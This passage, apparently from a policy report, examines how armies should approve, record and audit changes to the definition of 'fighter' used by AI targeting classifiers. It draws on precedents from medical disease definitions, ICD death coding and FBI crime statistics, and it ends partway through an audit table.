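The definition affected people's ratings for all four kinds of bias, but the effect was large only for linguistic bias, where the definition explained 4.4% of the variation in individual ratings. Agreement between raters was low except for political bias, so one person's rating of one article is weak evidence of what a definition implies. Dual coding can still measure an average shift over many cases, but a team needs several labellers to find out how a particular case should change.

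The longer definitions made a clear difference only for linguistic bias, and that difference was small. In the earlier experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines greatly improved agreement. The two results are consistent because the longer definitions here only added explanation and examples of the same idea. They lacked exclusions and rulings on borderline cases, the parts of a codebook used to settle disputes.

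Changing the definition made about 1.3 to 4 times as much difference to the models' ratings as to people's. The exception was Llama on gender bias, where it gave nearly every article the lowest rating. The models also reported almost the same confidence whatever the definition, so their answers gave no sign that a rating depended on it. An organisation that tests a new definition on a language model may therefore overestimate its effect on human labellers, and a test on people may underestimate its effect on a model. The test is best run on the people or model that will do the labelling.

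For every kind of bias except context, the definition mattered most for articles with middling ratings. A team with little time can learn the most about a new definition by dual-coding these borderline cases, which will show the clauses people disagree about. The team will also need a random sample to estimate how many people the change affects, because borderline cases alone would greatly inflate the estimate.

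## Approving a change of definition

Suppose an armed group starts using local delivery drivers to take its fighters to meeting points. Under the draft codebook, a driver counts as a member only if the driving is part of a specific attack, so an intelligence unit asks to count anyone who regularly drives for the group as a member. The unit may have learned something important about how the group fights, or it may be running out of people who meet the current definition. The definition owner, an official outside the unit, needs a procedure that works in either case.

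### Nine steps

The steps below are in the order in which an army would take them. The sample sizes and periods are illustrative.

| Step | Full version | Minimum in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Written request | The unit gives the old and new wording, its reason and the real cases that prompted it | One paragraph, still in writing |
| 2. Estimate | The data team counts the people who would enter and leave the category | A rough count from existing files |
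| 3. Dual coding | Separate groups of labellers apply the old and new wording to the same 600 files | 200 files, using the old labels already on record |
| 4. Legal review | A lawyer with a veto reads the wording and the files whose labels changed | May follow within three working days if the temporary change covers only the clearest cases |
| 5. Approval | The definition owner accepts, narrows or rejects the change | By telephone, but never by the unit itself |
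| 6. Relabelling and retraining | The data team corrects every affected label and stored example, then retrains the system | May wait while analysts apply the new wording by hand |
| 7. Accuracy check | People outside the data team check a fresh random sample under both definitions | May wait only until the retrained system is ready for use |
| 8. Notice | The owner tells everyone who uses the results what has changed | One paragraph, before anyone acts on the change |
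| 9. Expiry date | The old definition returns after six months unless the owner renews the change | Fourteen days |

Legal review comes after dual coding so that the lawyer can read real files that the change would add to the category. Relabelling starts only after approval, because a team that has already corrected thousands of labels has a strong reason to want the change approved.

In the drivers' case, the data team searches its records and finds 900 people whom analysts have described as driving for the group. The team then draws 300 files at random from the 10,000 people the system currently flags, and 300 from the 20,000 people with the next highest scores. Labellers code each file under both the old and the new wording, without knowing which is new.

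| Group sampled | Files | "Member" only under the new wording | "Member" only under the old wording | Estimated people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 10,000 flagged | 300 | 18 | 3 | 600 |
| The next 20,000 | 300 | 24 | 1 | 1,600 |

The new wording only adds people, so the four files that lost the label must be mistakes, and a few of the 42 additions probably are too. The total of 2,200 is well above the first estimate of 900, though it could easily be 700 too high or too low and leaves out everyone with a lower score. When the owner reads the 42 files, many turn out to describe taxi drivers who carried a fighter now and then, because the labellers understood "regularly" more loosely than the unit did. The owner can send the request back, or propose a narrower wording that covers only drivers who work under the group's orders and have that wording dual-coded too.

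The team should reuse the same 600 files for later changes, so that the owner can compare the current wording with both the original and last month's. These files must stay out of the training data, or the system will appear to perform better than it does. The team also needs to add new files from time to time, because people's roles change and an old sample gradually stops resembling the population.

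An expiry date makes the unit justify the change again once the initial urgency has passed. It works only if the data team keeps the old model and labels, because otherwise there is nothing to go back to.

### How medicine changes the definition of a disease

Medical panels regularly change the definitions of diseases, and a wider definition turns some healthy people into patients. In *Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases*, Doust, Vandvik and colleagues (2017) observed that these panels had no guidelines for making these changes. Their working group of 13 people, some from the World Health Organization and international networks of guideline writers, reviewed the literature, found 12 possible issues and reduced them to a checklist of eight items. The right-hand column below adapts each item to the fighter classifier.

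| Checklist item | Equivalent for a fighter classifier |
|---|---|
| Definition changes | What exactly differs between the old and new wording? |
| Number of people affected | How many people enter the category, and how many leave it? |
| Trigger | Did new facts about the group prompt the request, or a shortage of names? |
| Prognostic ability | Do the people whom the change adds go on to take part in attacks? |
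| Precision and accuracy of the definition | Do separate labellers reach the same answer, and is it right? |
| Potential benefits | Which attacks could the change help to prevent? |
| Potential harms | Who could lose protection by mistake? |
| Balance between harms and benefits | Do the benefits justify the harms? |

Most of the checklist transfers easily, but prognosis is a problem. Doctors can follow people who fall just inside a new definition and see how many become ill. An army that kills the people it flags never learns what they would have done. It would have to check old files, for example to see how many of the group's former drivers later fought.

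War also differs from medicine in who bears the harms and who benefits. A patient bears most of a treatment's risks, receives most of its benefits and can usually refuse it. When an army widens its definition of a fighter, its own soldiers and civilians may benefit while other people bear the harm without any say. The owner therefore can't simply add up the harms and benefits under the last item, and the law has to set limits that no expected benefit can override.

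Doust and colleagues wanted guideline panels to pilot and validate the checklist, so it is better to treat it as a good set of questions than as a proven safeguard. In Bond University's *Experts release new rules for panels*, Doust says a definition should change "only when there is strong evidence of benefit". She adds that a wider definition can divert resources to people with milder problems and make it harder for sicker patients to get care. An army has a similar problem if its analysts spend their time on drivers and miss the people who plan attacks.

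#### How often panels widen a disease

*Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence that such panels need a checklist. It covers 16 publications by expert panels on 14 conditions common in the United States. Ten of the publications proposed wider definitions, one proposed a narrower one, and the effect of the other five was unclear. Some panels created a category of "pre-disease", such as pre-hypertension for people whose blood pressure was slightly raised. Others lowered a threshold, or introduced tests that would identify more people or identify them earlier.

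No panel rigorously assessed the harm its change might do. Only six of the 15 panels mentioned possible harms, and they did so briefly. The panel that revised the criteria for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) described the main drawback as a rise in the number of people diagnosed, but expected the rise to be negligible.

On the 14 panels that published disclosures, an average of 75% of members had financial ties to drug or device companies, and members with such ties chaired 12 of the panels. Three companies that sold drugs for high blood pressure each had ties to eight of the 11 people on the panel that created the category of pre-hypertension.

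Moynihan and colleagues say their data can't show that the money caused the widening, because they had no comparison group. The one panel that narrowed a definition, on anaemia in kidney disease, had ties among 88% of its members. The study therefore adds little to the case against letting a unit approve its own definition.

The finding about harms is more useful. The panel members published their reasoning under their own names, where other doctors could criticise it, and still didn't properly explain who might be harmed. A unit that works in secret is even less likely to volunteer that explanation, so the request form should require it. Moynihan and colleagues could count the changes only because the panels had published them, and an outsider can't do the same with an army's secret codebooks.

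#### Counting who would be added

Even a simple count of the people affected by a new definition can go wrong. In January 2025 an international commission proposed a new definition of obesity to replace the usual one based on body mass index (BMI), a ratio of weight to height. Hwang and Laiteerapong (2026) applied both definitions to American survey data in *Beyond BMI*. In 2021–2023, 43% of adults were obese by BMI and 61% under the new criteria, a difference of more than 42 million people. But *The impact of the Lancet Commission definition of obesity on its prevalence*, which used Chinese data, found that the new definition reduced the share of people classified as obese from 44.5% to 33.8% among men and from 26.7% to 24.1% among women.

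The studies used different versions of the definition, as well as different populations and BMI cut-offs. The Chinese study required both a high BMI and a large waist, so it could only remove people from the category. *Implications of a New Obesity Definition Among the All of Us Cohort* explains that the commission also counts people with two raised body measurements, whatever their BMI. An estimate for a classifier should therefore apply the full proposed wording to the population in which the army will use it.

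### Coding the same deaths twice

Government statisticians have used dual coding for decades. Every 10 to 20 years, health authorities revise the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the list of codes that countries use to record why people died. The United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth with deaths in 1999. To find out what the move did to the figures, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took deaths from 1996 that already had ICD-9 codes and coded them again under ICD-10. They covered 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths. For each cause, they calculated:

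comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9

The final ratios below come from the CDC's *Comparability ratio*, a page by the US public health agency.

| Cause of death | Preliminary ratio | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | 1.5812 |
| Nephritis and related kidney disease | 1.2320 | 1.2555 |
| HIV | 1.0637 | 1.0821 |
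| Cancer | 1.0068 | 1.0093 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | 0.6974 |

The change of definition alone therefore raised recorded deaths from Alzheimer's disease by more than half. About 95% of the increase came from deaths that ICD-9 had classified as "presenile dementia". To compare 1998 with 1999 fairly, a researcher multiplies the 1998 death rate by the ratio.

The preliminary ratios left out most of the difficult certificates, because the coding software had rejected about 20% of all records and staff had coded only 13,703 of those by hand in time. The final ratios were still close to the preliminary ones, which is encouraging for anyone who has to dual-code quickly. But difficult files may matter more for an army, since disputes over who counts as a fighter are mostly about difficult cases.

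Cases can move both into and out of a category while the ratio stays near 1, as happened with Claude's protest totals when the Crowd Counting Consortium revised its codebook. Many deaths moved into the cancer category from pneumonia, while others moved out of it to HIV or to tumours of uncertain type. The CDC also warns against applying the ratios to particular ages, races or sexes, because causes of death differ between groups. Similarly, if a change adds 7% to an army's list, almost all of the additions could come from one town or one occupation.

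The measured effect can become outdated quickly. Doctors were writing "Alzheimer's-type dementia" on more certificates each year, and ICD-9 counted those deaths as presenile dementia. Anderson and colleagues calculated that the ratio for Alzheimer's disease would have been at least 1.69 for 1998 deaths and perhaps 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999 deaths. So a dual-coded sample only three years old could have seriously understated the change, which is a good reason to set an expiry date.

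Dual coding can also expose faulty software. Some of the apparent fall in deaths from viral hepatitis and tuberculosis came from errors in the coding program's decision tables, which the statisticians planned to correct before publishing the final 1999 figures.

The statisticians published their preliminary ratios in May 2001, more than two years after the new codes took effect. They could wait because a late ratio can still correct a death rate, but an army needs its ratio before it acts. An army could probably share a ratio more easily than the codebook itself, because a statement such as "the new definition covers 1.4 times as many people as the old one" reveals no names, sources or methods. The army could give that ratio to a legislative committee at once and perhaps even publish it.

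### The FBI's two counts of rape

For more than 80 years, the FBI's national crime statistics defined rape as "carnal knowledge of a female forcibly and against her will". According to the FBI's *Rape addendum* to its 2013 figures, an advisory board of police representatives recommended a new definition, and the FBI's director approved it in December 2011. The new definition removed the requirement of force and included male victims and more kinds of sexual assault. The FBI began collecting figures under it in January 2013.

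The FBI estimated the effect using detailed records from police forces that already reported the additional offences separately. The old definition covered 26,994 of the offences in those records and the new one 38,250, an increase of 41.7%. The calculation used the same number of rapes of women under both definitions, so it couldn't measure any effect of dropping the word "forcibly".

The FBI then published both counts for several years. The figures below come from its *Crime in the United States by Volume and Rate per 100,000 Inhabitants*.

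| Year | Old definition | Revised definition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 85,141 | No figure | |
| 2013 | 82,109 | 113,695 | 38% |
| 2016 | 96,970 | 132,414 | 37% |
| 2019 | 98,213 | 139,815 | 42% |

The revised figure for 2013 was 34% higher than the 2012 figure, but under the old definition the number fell by 4%. The parallel series also shows that rape increased between 2013 and 2019 under either definition, so the new wording didn't cause the later rise.

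Both columns are estimates, because many police forces could at first report under only one definition and the FBI had to convert their figures. An army can compare two definitions directly by running the old and new versions of its classifier on the same files. But it should send only one of the two resulting lists to the officers who choose targets, because an officer under pressure would be tempted to use the longer one.

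Changing a category's definition but keeping its name can also cause problems in totals that include the category. In 2019 the FBI's total for violent crime still used the old definition of rape, although the same table gave the revised count and a footnote explained the difference. When a classifier's definition changes, the notice to users has to reach people who see only a total, such as a commander who receives a weekly number of "operatives identified".

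The FBI's change took more than a year to take effect, and some police forces still weren't ready. That pace was reasonable for crime statistics but would be too slow for an army at war. The FBI could also explain the new definition to the public, whereas an army may have to tell only people with security clearance. Those people, at least, should receive the exact wording.

### What an emergency can shorten

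Much of the work can be done quickly. If a labeller needs ten minutes for each file, ten labellers can apply a new wording to 200 files in under three and a half hours. In the drivers' case, this smaller sample would make the estimate of 2,200 uncertain by about 1,200 instead of 700, but the owner could still tell a change that adds 2,000 people from one that adds 10,000.

The emergency version saves further time by comparing the new labels with those already on record. In the full version, a second group applies the old wording again, because labellers' standards can drift, as they did in Levari's experiments with coloured dots. An owner who approves an urgent change based on the recorded labels should have a second group apply the old wording within days.

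Retraining can wait because analysts can apply a new rule by hand to the files they review. If the rule is wrong, it then affects dozens of people a day instead of every resident the system scores. Until the model is retrained, the unit must not quote the old accuracy figure for the new category.

Even an emergency change needs the written request, the rough count, the decision by someone outside the unit, the notice and the expiry date. Each takes minutes, and without them nobody could later establish that the category had changed. The second renewal of an emergency change should require every step of the full review, because otherwise the owner could keep renewing a fourteen-day change indefinitely without one.

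Changes that remove people from a target list should have a faster approval process. If analysts discover that the training labels include civil defence workers, the unit should be able to stop flagging them immediately and ask for approval afterwards. An army may miss someone dangerous as a result, but it can put that person back on the list.

### How changes escape the procedure

The simplest way to avoid review is to call a change a clarification. When the United States adopted ICD-10, the new rules counted a death as a motor vehicle accident only if the certificate made clear that a motor vehicle was involved. American officials then decided that an accident on a road or highway was enough. Anderson and colleagues report that this convention alone raised the comparability ratio for such deaths from 0.8527 to 0.9754. The large fall in pneumonia deaths came from a broader rule for choosing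 another cause when pneumonia was a consequence of that cause, and had little to do with what counts as pneumonia.

These statisticians disclosed their change, but a unit could present an equally large one as guidance on wording. Dual coding shows whether a revision is only a clarification. A clarification settles cases that labellers found unclear and leaves the codebook's decided cases unchanged. If a revision reverses a decided case, or changes many more labels in the fixed sample than a simple rewording would, the owner should treat it as a change of definition.

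A category can also widen with no new wording. According to *Potential consequences of changing disease classifications*, a JAMA article, a disease can change through its formal definition, new tests or a shift in the implicit threshold. For a classifier, the equivalent of a new test is a new source of data, such as a feed of phone locations that lets it flag more people. Lavender's threshold reportedly fell on days when there were few targets, and a procedure that covered only the codebook would have missed this. The usual sign is a jump in the number of people flagged without a new version of the codebook. The data team can then run the old settings on the new cases to find out how much of the jump is due to the change in settings.

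A series of small changes is harder to notice than one large change. If an owner approves ten changes that each add 5% to the category, it ends up 63% larger. In medicine, for example, Moynihan and colleagues cite a 1999 calculation that new definitions of high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes and overweight would together label 75% of American adults as diseased. Comparing each version with the one before won't reveal the total change, so the team should also compare the current wording with the original on the fixed sample. The owner could require a full review whenever the category has grown by more than 10% since the last one.

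Old labels can also get mixed with new ones. The FBI carefully kept parallel series for its old and revised definitions of rape, but its public website, the Crime Data Explorer, added the two counts together. According to a notice in the Illinois State Police's *Updated Rape Information on the CDE* (2024), the website displayed 1,346,134 rapes for 2017 to 2023, when the correct figure was 891,094. The displayed number rose by 14% between 2017 and 2023, while the number under the revised definition fell by about 8%.

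The FBI investigated only after people who used the figures raised concerns. They had access to the figures because the website was public, but outsiders can't see a secret training set. An army's data team would have to look for the problem itself, by taking files that describe the same kind of work from before and after a change and checking whether their labels agree. If drivers are labeled "not a member" in last year's files and "member" in this year's, the system is learning from two definitions.

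## Documenting a definition and its history

When labellers marked drivers "not a member" in last year's files and "member" in this year's, the data team needs to know which wording of the definition each labeller followed. It can look this up if the army keeps a definition record, a dated file that lists the category definition, its owner, its versions and the measured effect of each change. Without one, the wording may be in a codebook, the threshold in a software setting and a lawyer's objection in an old email, and the people who could explain how they relate may have left.

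### A record for the invented army

The record below covers the hypothetical change that expanded a target list from 10,000 names to 30,000. It uses the same four counts as before and adds an assumption about the make-up of the first list. A real record would give a margin of error for each estimate.

| Entry | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A member has a lasting role in the group and commands, carries out or prepares specific attacks, or is armed by the group and expected to fight | A member has a lasting role in the group and does a job that a soldier would normally do for a state |
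| Legal source | Red Cross guidance of 2009 | Functional membership test in the US Law of War Manual |
| Owner | A named official outside the unit | The same official |
| In force | 2 February to 1 March 2026 | 2 March to 1 September 2026, unless the owner renews it |
| Boundary cases | Bomb maker, unarmed cook, supply driver and pay clerk are not members | All four are members |
| Labelling instructions | Mark thin or contradictory evidence "indeterminate" and treat the person as a civilian | Unchanged, but the data team has relabelled all stored examples |
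| Proxies | None; two sources must describe the person's work | Unchanged |
| Threshold | Flags 500 of the 965,000 people outside both definitions | Flags 3,000 of them |
| Accuracy check, on a random sample of the list | 85% correct under version 1, 95% under version 2 | 53% correct under version 1, 90% under version 2 |
| Measured effect | 10,000 people flagged | 30,000 flagged. The wording alone would have added 9,000 and the threshold alone 4,000; the other 7,000 appear only with both |
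| Dissent | None | The legal adviser allowed the change but wanted clerks left out. An analyst warned that many cooks had no choice about the work |

A commander who saw each version's precision only under its own wording would think the system had improved from 85% to 90%. Under the first wording, precision fell from 85% to 53%, though the list now includes 16,000 fighters, up from 8,500. Of the 20,000 added names, 7,500 are fighters, 10,000 are support workers and 2,500 are neither. Critics and supporters of the change can both use the record to argue from the same figures.

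Retraining changes the scores, so the threshold entry gives the number of outsiders flagged. In this case the army flags six times as many people who don't belong to the group under either definition.

Written dissent matters most when someone senior overrules it. The public knows about Colonel Meagher's objections to the boat strikes only through later reports. If the record includes each objection, its date and the owner's answer, nobody can later claim that the problem was impossible to foresee. People may be reluctant to put an objection in a file that their commander reads, so the legal adviser should be able to enter it for them anonymously.

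The record is useful as a history if the owner corrects mistakes by adding new entries, never overwriting old ones, and if the system stamps every label and flag with the version number of the definition in force. An investigator who asks why a man was on the list in March can then find out whether he would have been on it under February's definition. A single page with the same headings would be enough for the housing office's complaints filter.

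### Datasheets and model cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard list of questions for people who create a dataset in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model. Both influenced later templates, including *TechOps* (2025), a set of forms for documenting systems under European law.

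Someone who fills in a datasheet describes each example's label, how the labelling was done, and whether the information was observed directly or inferred. Honest answers would reveal many proxies. But the questions about later changes cover whether the creators will update the dataset, for instance to correct labelling errors, and whether old versions will stay available. An army that relabelled every cook as a member could record this as a correction. It would not be asked whether the label's meaning had changed or how many people the change affected.

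Model cards cover the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones, its intended uses, test data, performance and threshold. Mitchell and colleagues' example card, for a model that detects smiles, warns against using the model to detect emotion, because the labellers judged only how a face looked. Such warnings are a good way to separate a target concept from something that resembles it. Model cards are again weaker for comparisons over time. The card for version 2 in the invented example could truthfully report 90% precision on freshly labelled test data. A conscientious author might mention the new wording under "version", but the form doesn't require testing the new model against the old definition.

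Neither form was designed to document a definition and its history, but both are still worth filling in. The simplest fix is to attach the definition record to both forms and put its version number beside every accuracy figure.

### How often researchers leave the concept undefined

A form is little help to people who have not decided what they are measuring. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied how common this is in language model research by reviewing benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models on abilities such as reasoning or qualities such as harmlessness. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and found 2,189 candidates. A language model and then people screened these down to 445, and 29 experts answered a fixed set of questions about each.

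In 99 of 447 answers (22%), the experts said the paper did not explicitly define the phenomenon it set out to measure. (The answers slightly outnumber the papers.) They judged the phenomenon's definition to be contested in 225 of 455 answers and widely agreed in 203, and the phenomenon to be undefined in 27. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their test measured what it was supposed to.

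The counts are approximate. Two experts each reviewed a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged about 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covered academic tests of language models, so it doesn't show how often a police force or an army leaves a category undefined. The 22% is still striking, because these researchers were publishing tests for others to use and knew that reviewers would read them.

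A test of "reasoning" can be useful even if researchers disagree about what the word means, as long as the test's makers state which meaning they chose. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the concept precisely, stating what the definition leaves out, and measuring the concept's parts separately. They also advise researchers who adapt an older dataset to explain each change and compare results on the new version with results on the original. That comparison would have exposed the fall from 85% to 53%, but counting the people who moved into the category takes dual coding.

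### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some documentation for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing, hiring, education and credit. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires providers to govern their training and test data properly, including how the data are labelled and their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". For a tool like COMPAS, that would include the assumption that arrests represent crimes.

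Providers must also keep a technical file. Among its required contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, are:

- the "main classification choices" and the reasons for key design choices;
- labelling procedures;
- accuracy measures, with an explanation of why they suit the system;
- the system's relation to earlier versions, and relevant changes over its lifetime;
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

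Most of a definition record would fit under these headings. A regulator could reasonably read "main classification choices" to include the decision about who falls into a category, though a provider might take it to mean software design. The duty to describe changes is also open to interpretation. Neither text requires a provider to name the person who approved a definition, keep objections to it, or test a new version against the old wording. A provider could therefore comply by describing version 2 in full and saying only that it had "updated the labels".

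These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them because the technical standards were not ready. According to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, by the law firm Cooley, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as policing and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Cooley also gives 2 August 2030 as the date for systems intended for public authorities, but in the original Act that was the deadline for those already on the market.

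Older systems are otherwise exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether a new category definition would count as a design change if the software stayed the same. A provider could therefore widen an old system's category by relabelling its data and argue that the design had not changed.

The Act would not apply to the invented army, because it excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the July amendments kept this exclusion. The Act's preamble justifies it partly by the EU treaties and partly by the special character of defence policy, which is subject to international law (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*). International law binds armies, but it contains no equivalent of the technical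 file.

The word "exclusively" limits the gap, so a system that a police force also uses for ordinary crime should still be covered. But as a post on Verfassungsblog points out, national security is hard to separate from public security in practice, and a classifier that looks for members of a terrorist group could be presented as serving either.

### American rules and bills

The main American rule on military autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that has never had a clear definition, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It also sets up a review process for autonomous weapons. The directive is about weapons that act with some independence, which differ from a tool that ranks people for an analyst to consider. Members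 of the House of Representatives want to extend it to target selection and mission planning, which one defence analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change".

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask, among other things, how the new version would guard against the risks of relying on AI for targeting recommendations, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

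Several members of Congress have proposed more detailed rules. The table draws on Liang's article and a section-by-section analysis, Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The final column is a judgement about the proposals as those sources describe them.

| Proposal | Relevant requirement | Does it reach the category definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill | Records of the data and logic behind target selection; a store of reports on failures and near misses | Possibly, depending on what "logic" includes |
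| House defence bill | A revised directive that deals with traceability and auditing, including for systems that recommend targets | Only if the Pentagon chooses to include it |
| Senator Schiff's bill | A named commander for each engagement or class of engagements; tests with a realistic civilian presence; operators who check results against the law | Partly, through the legal check |
| Senator Gillibrand's bill | Documentation and audits of high-consequence uses; extra human review of uncertain results | Possibly, through the documentation |
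| Senator Kelly's bill | Retention of records about targeting decisions | Probably not, since it concerns decisions |
| Senator Slotkin's bill | For an exemption from its limits on autonomous weapons, an error rate no higher than that of trained people | No |

The Senate's phrase "target selection data and logic" comes closest to requiring a definition record, but it can be read in two ways. It could mean that the military must keep the codebook, its versions and the threshold, which would supply much of that record. If it instead means a log of why the system picked each target, an investigator could read thousands of entries without learning that the category had widened over that period. Adding a few words to the bill, such as "including each version of any category definition applied to persons", would settle which meaning applies.

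Senator Schiff's bill would also support dissent by protecting whistleblowers and requiring detailed records of how the military selected its targets, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*.

Senator Slotkin's comparison with human error has the same weakness as Lavender's 90% figure. Suppose that trained analysts are wrong about 20% of the people they select. The invented army's system is wrong about 10% of its list under the wide definition and 47% under the narrow one, so whether it passes her test depends on the choice of definition, which her bill does not mention. The Senate defence bill adopted the limits in her bill but left out the exemption that included this test.

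According to Just Security, the bills give little guidance on what information the military must keep to reconstruct a decision made with AI. They concentrate on the final decision to use force and give much less coverage to target development, the earlier work of building a target list, where a category definition has most of its effect. A separate bipartisan House bill, described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), has a similar focus, since it would write human oversight of AI weapons into law. Even with such oversight, an officer can judge every name carefully and still apply a definition that nobody outside the unit has seen.

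These provisions could still be dropped, since the two chambers usually negotiate a joint defence bill and vote on it in December or January. Testing may also be weaker than the Senate text implies, because it relies on a Pentagon testing office whose budget, according to Liang, the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

Congress can ask for a definition without passing a law, but its members often lack basic facts. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that the committee's leaders did not know how the military was using AI in its strikes on Iran. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Such questions can easily stop at error rates and human approval. To reach the definition, a member would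 need to ask which written rule decides who counts as a fighter, when it last changed, who approved the change and how many people it added. If an official could answer only the first question, that would show that no proper record exists.

### British practice

Britain has nothing in force equivalent to the American bills. In 2022 its Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles for AI, covering the effect on people, human responsibility, understanding of the system, bias and harm, and reliability. A 2024 directive on dependable AI turns these principles into duties for the teams that build and use AI. An official could cite the principle on understanding to demand a written category definition, but the principles mainly concern conduct and performance.

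A definition record is also less useful if nobody checks it against results. Overton's *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), written for the British charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm.

### What has to stay secret

Armies have good reasons to withhold parts of the record. If a group learns that changing phones every few months raises a person's score, its fighters can keep their phones and avoid attention, while other people who change phones still attract it. Disclosing proxies can also expose a source. If the group reads that analysts use its payroll, it will know that somebody has copied it. An exact threshold is useful to an enemy who can work out how the system scores people.

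The wording of the definition is much less sensitive. The Department of Defense publishes its Law of War Manual, including its signs of membership, and has fought several wars while those tests were public. A group that learns its cooks count as members can do little except disguise them or manage without them. Publishing exclusions is riskier, because a rule that rescue workers are not members gives fighters a reason to pose as them. But the laws of war already protect medical staff openly, and an army can keep its methods for spotting impostors secret.

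Publishing a definition can also protect people. If a rule makes cooks targets but is kept secret, cooks who are free to quit won't know they have a reason to.

For the invented change, the army could publish a three-sentence summary: "The definition now includes people who do support work for the group, such as cooks, drivers and clerks. It covers 1.75 times as many people as before, and the list of people flagged has tripled. The change lapses on 1 September unless the owner renews it." The summary needs both ratios because the first doesn't show the effect of the lower threshold. Publishing even this much might sometimes help an enemy, for example by revealing that the army is about to attack supply lines. The owner could then delay publication until a fixed date, as long as the cleared reviewers got the full record at once.

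European law already has a working model for such reviewers. When police, immigration or asylum authorities build certain high-risk systems themselves, Article 78 of the AI Act lets them keep the technical file on their own premises. Regulators can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may see it. The Act's military exclusion means this rule does not apply to armies. But the arrangement does not depend on the file being about policing, so a legislature could apply it to an inspector general or a committee's cleared staff.

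Reviewers who see a secret record years later also need to know that nobody has rewritten it. A cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file, can help because any change to the file produces a different string. The army could publish the hash on the day the owner approves a version and keep the file secret. It should add random text to the file first so that outsiders can't use the hash to test guesses at the wording. A reviewer can later recalculate the hash to check whether the file is the one that existed on that date.

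Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding a definition, and it can keep the record from the army itself. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* questions whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to check the proprietary systems it buys. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that firms can obstruct the EU AI Act's transparency duties by claiming basic functions as trade secrets. A supplier may fairly protect its training methods and code, but not the rule for deciding who is a fighter, which it did not invent. To avoid blank entries in its own record, an army that buys a classifier should require in the contract that the supplier hand over every version of the labels, threshold and instructions, and give notice before changing any of them.

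## Auditing which definition a system really applies

A definition record contains only what an army chose to write down. To find out whether the system applies that definition, an auditor needs reviewers who don't work for the unit that runs the system, and access to the system's files.

The invented army makes a convenient subject because its true numbers are available for comparison. Of the 1,000,000 people it watches, its system flags 16,000 fighters, 11,000 support workers and 3,000 others. Suppose the army has published only the narrow definition, and an auditor suspects that the system applies the wide one, which adds support workers. The auditor would take these steps:

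1. Obtain every dated version of the definition, with its labelling instructions and threshold.
2. Copy the list as it stood on a chosen day and draw 300 names from it at random.
3. Mix in files on people whom the system did not flag, and hide all the scores.
4. Have independent reviewers label each file under the published definition.
5. Have a separate group label the same files under the rival definition.
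6. Compare the results by role, such as police officer or civil defence worker.
7. Run boundary cases through the system and inspect its training labels.
8. Search the logs for changes of threshold that the record leaves out.

The first step can be difficult. General Francis Donovan, who leads US Southern Command, told Congress in March 2026 that the military chooses which boats to strike based on what the people on board are doing and whether they are members of a designated group, according to the Lead Inspector General's quarterly report, *Operation Southern Spear* (2026). Five months earlier, officials had reportedly told Representative Jacobs that a connection to such a group was enough. The rule may have narrowed in between, or one of the accounts may be imprecise. An auditor without the dated text of the rule would have to test both versions.

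### What 300 files can show

Suppose the reviewers decide that 160 of the 300 flagged people meet the narrow definition. Precision under that definition is then 53%. Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure, so the auditor also reports a margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share found in the sample and n is the number of files. A range calculated this way contains the true figure about 95% of the time. The margin is 5.6 percentage points, so fighters probably make up between 48% and 59% of the list, or 14,300 to 17,700 people. If the second group finds that 270 of the 300 meet the wide definition, precision under that definition is 90%, give or take 3.4 points. The two results are much too far apart for chance to explain.

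The length of the list hardly matters, since a sample of 300 files would give nearly the same margin of error for a list of 300,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many files. If two people read each of the 300 files under each definition, and each reading takes 20 minutes, ten reviewers can finish in a working week.

A breakdown by role is often more informative than the totals.

| Role | Flagged people in the sample | Meet the narrow definition | Meet the wide definition |
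|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters and commanders | 160 | 160 | 160 |
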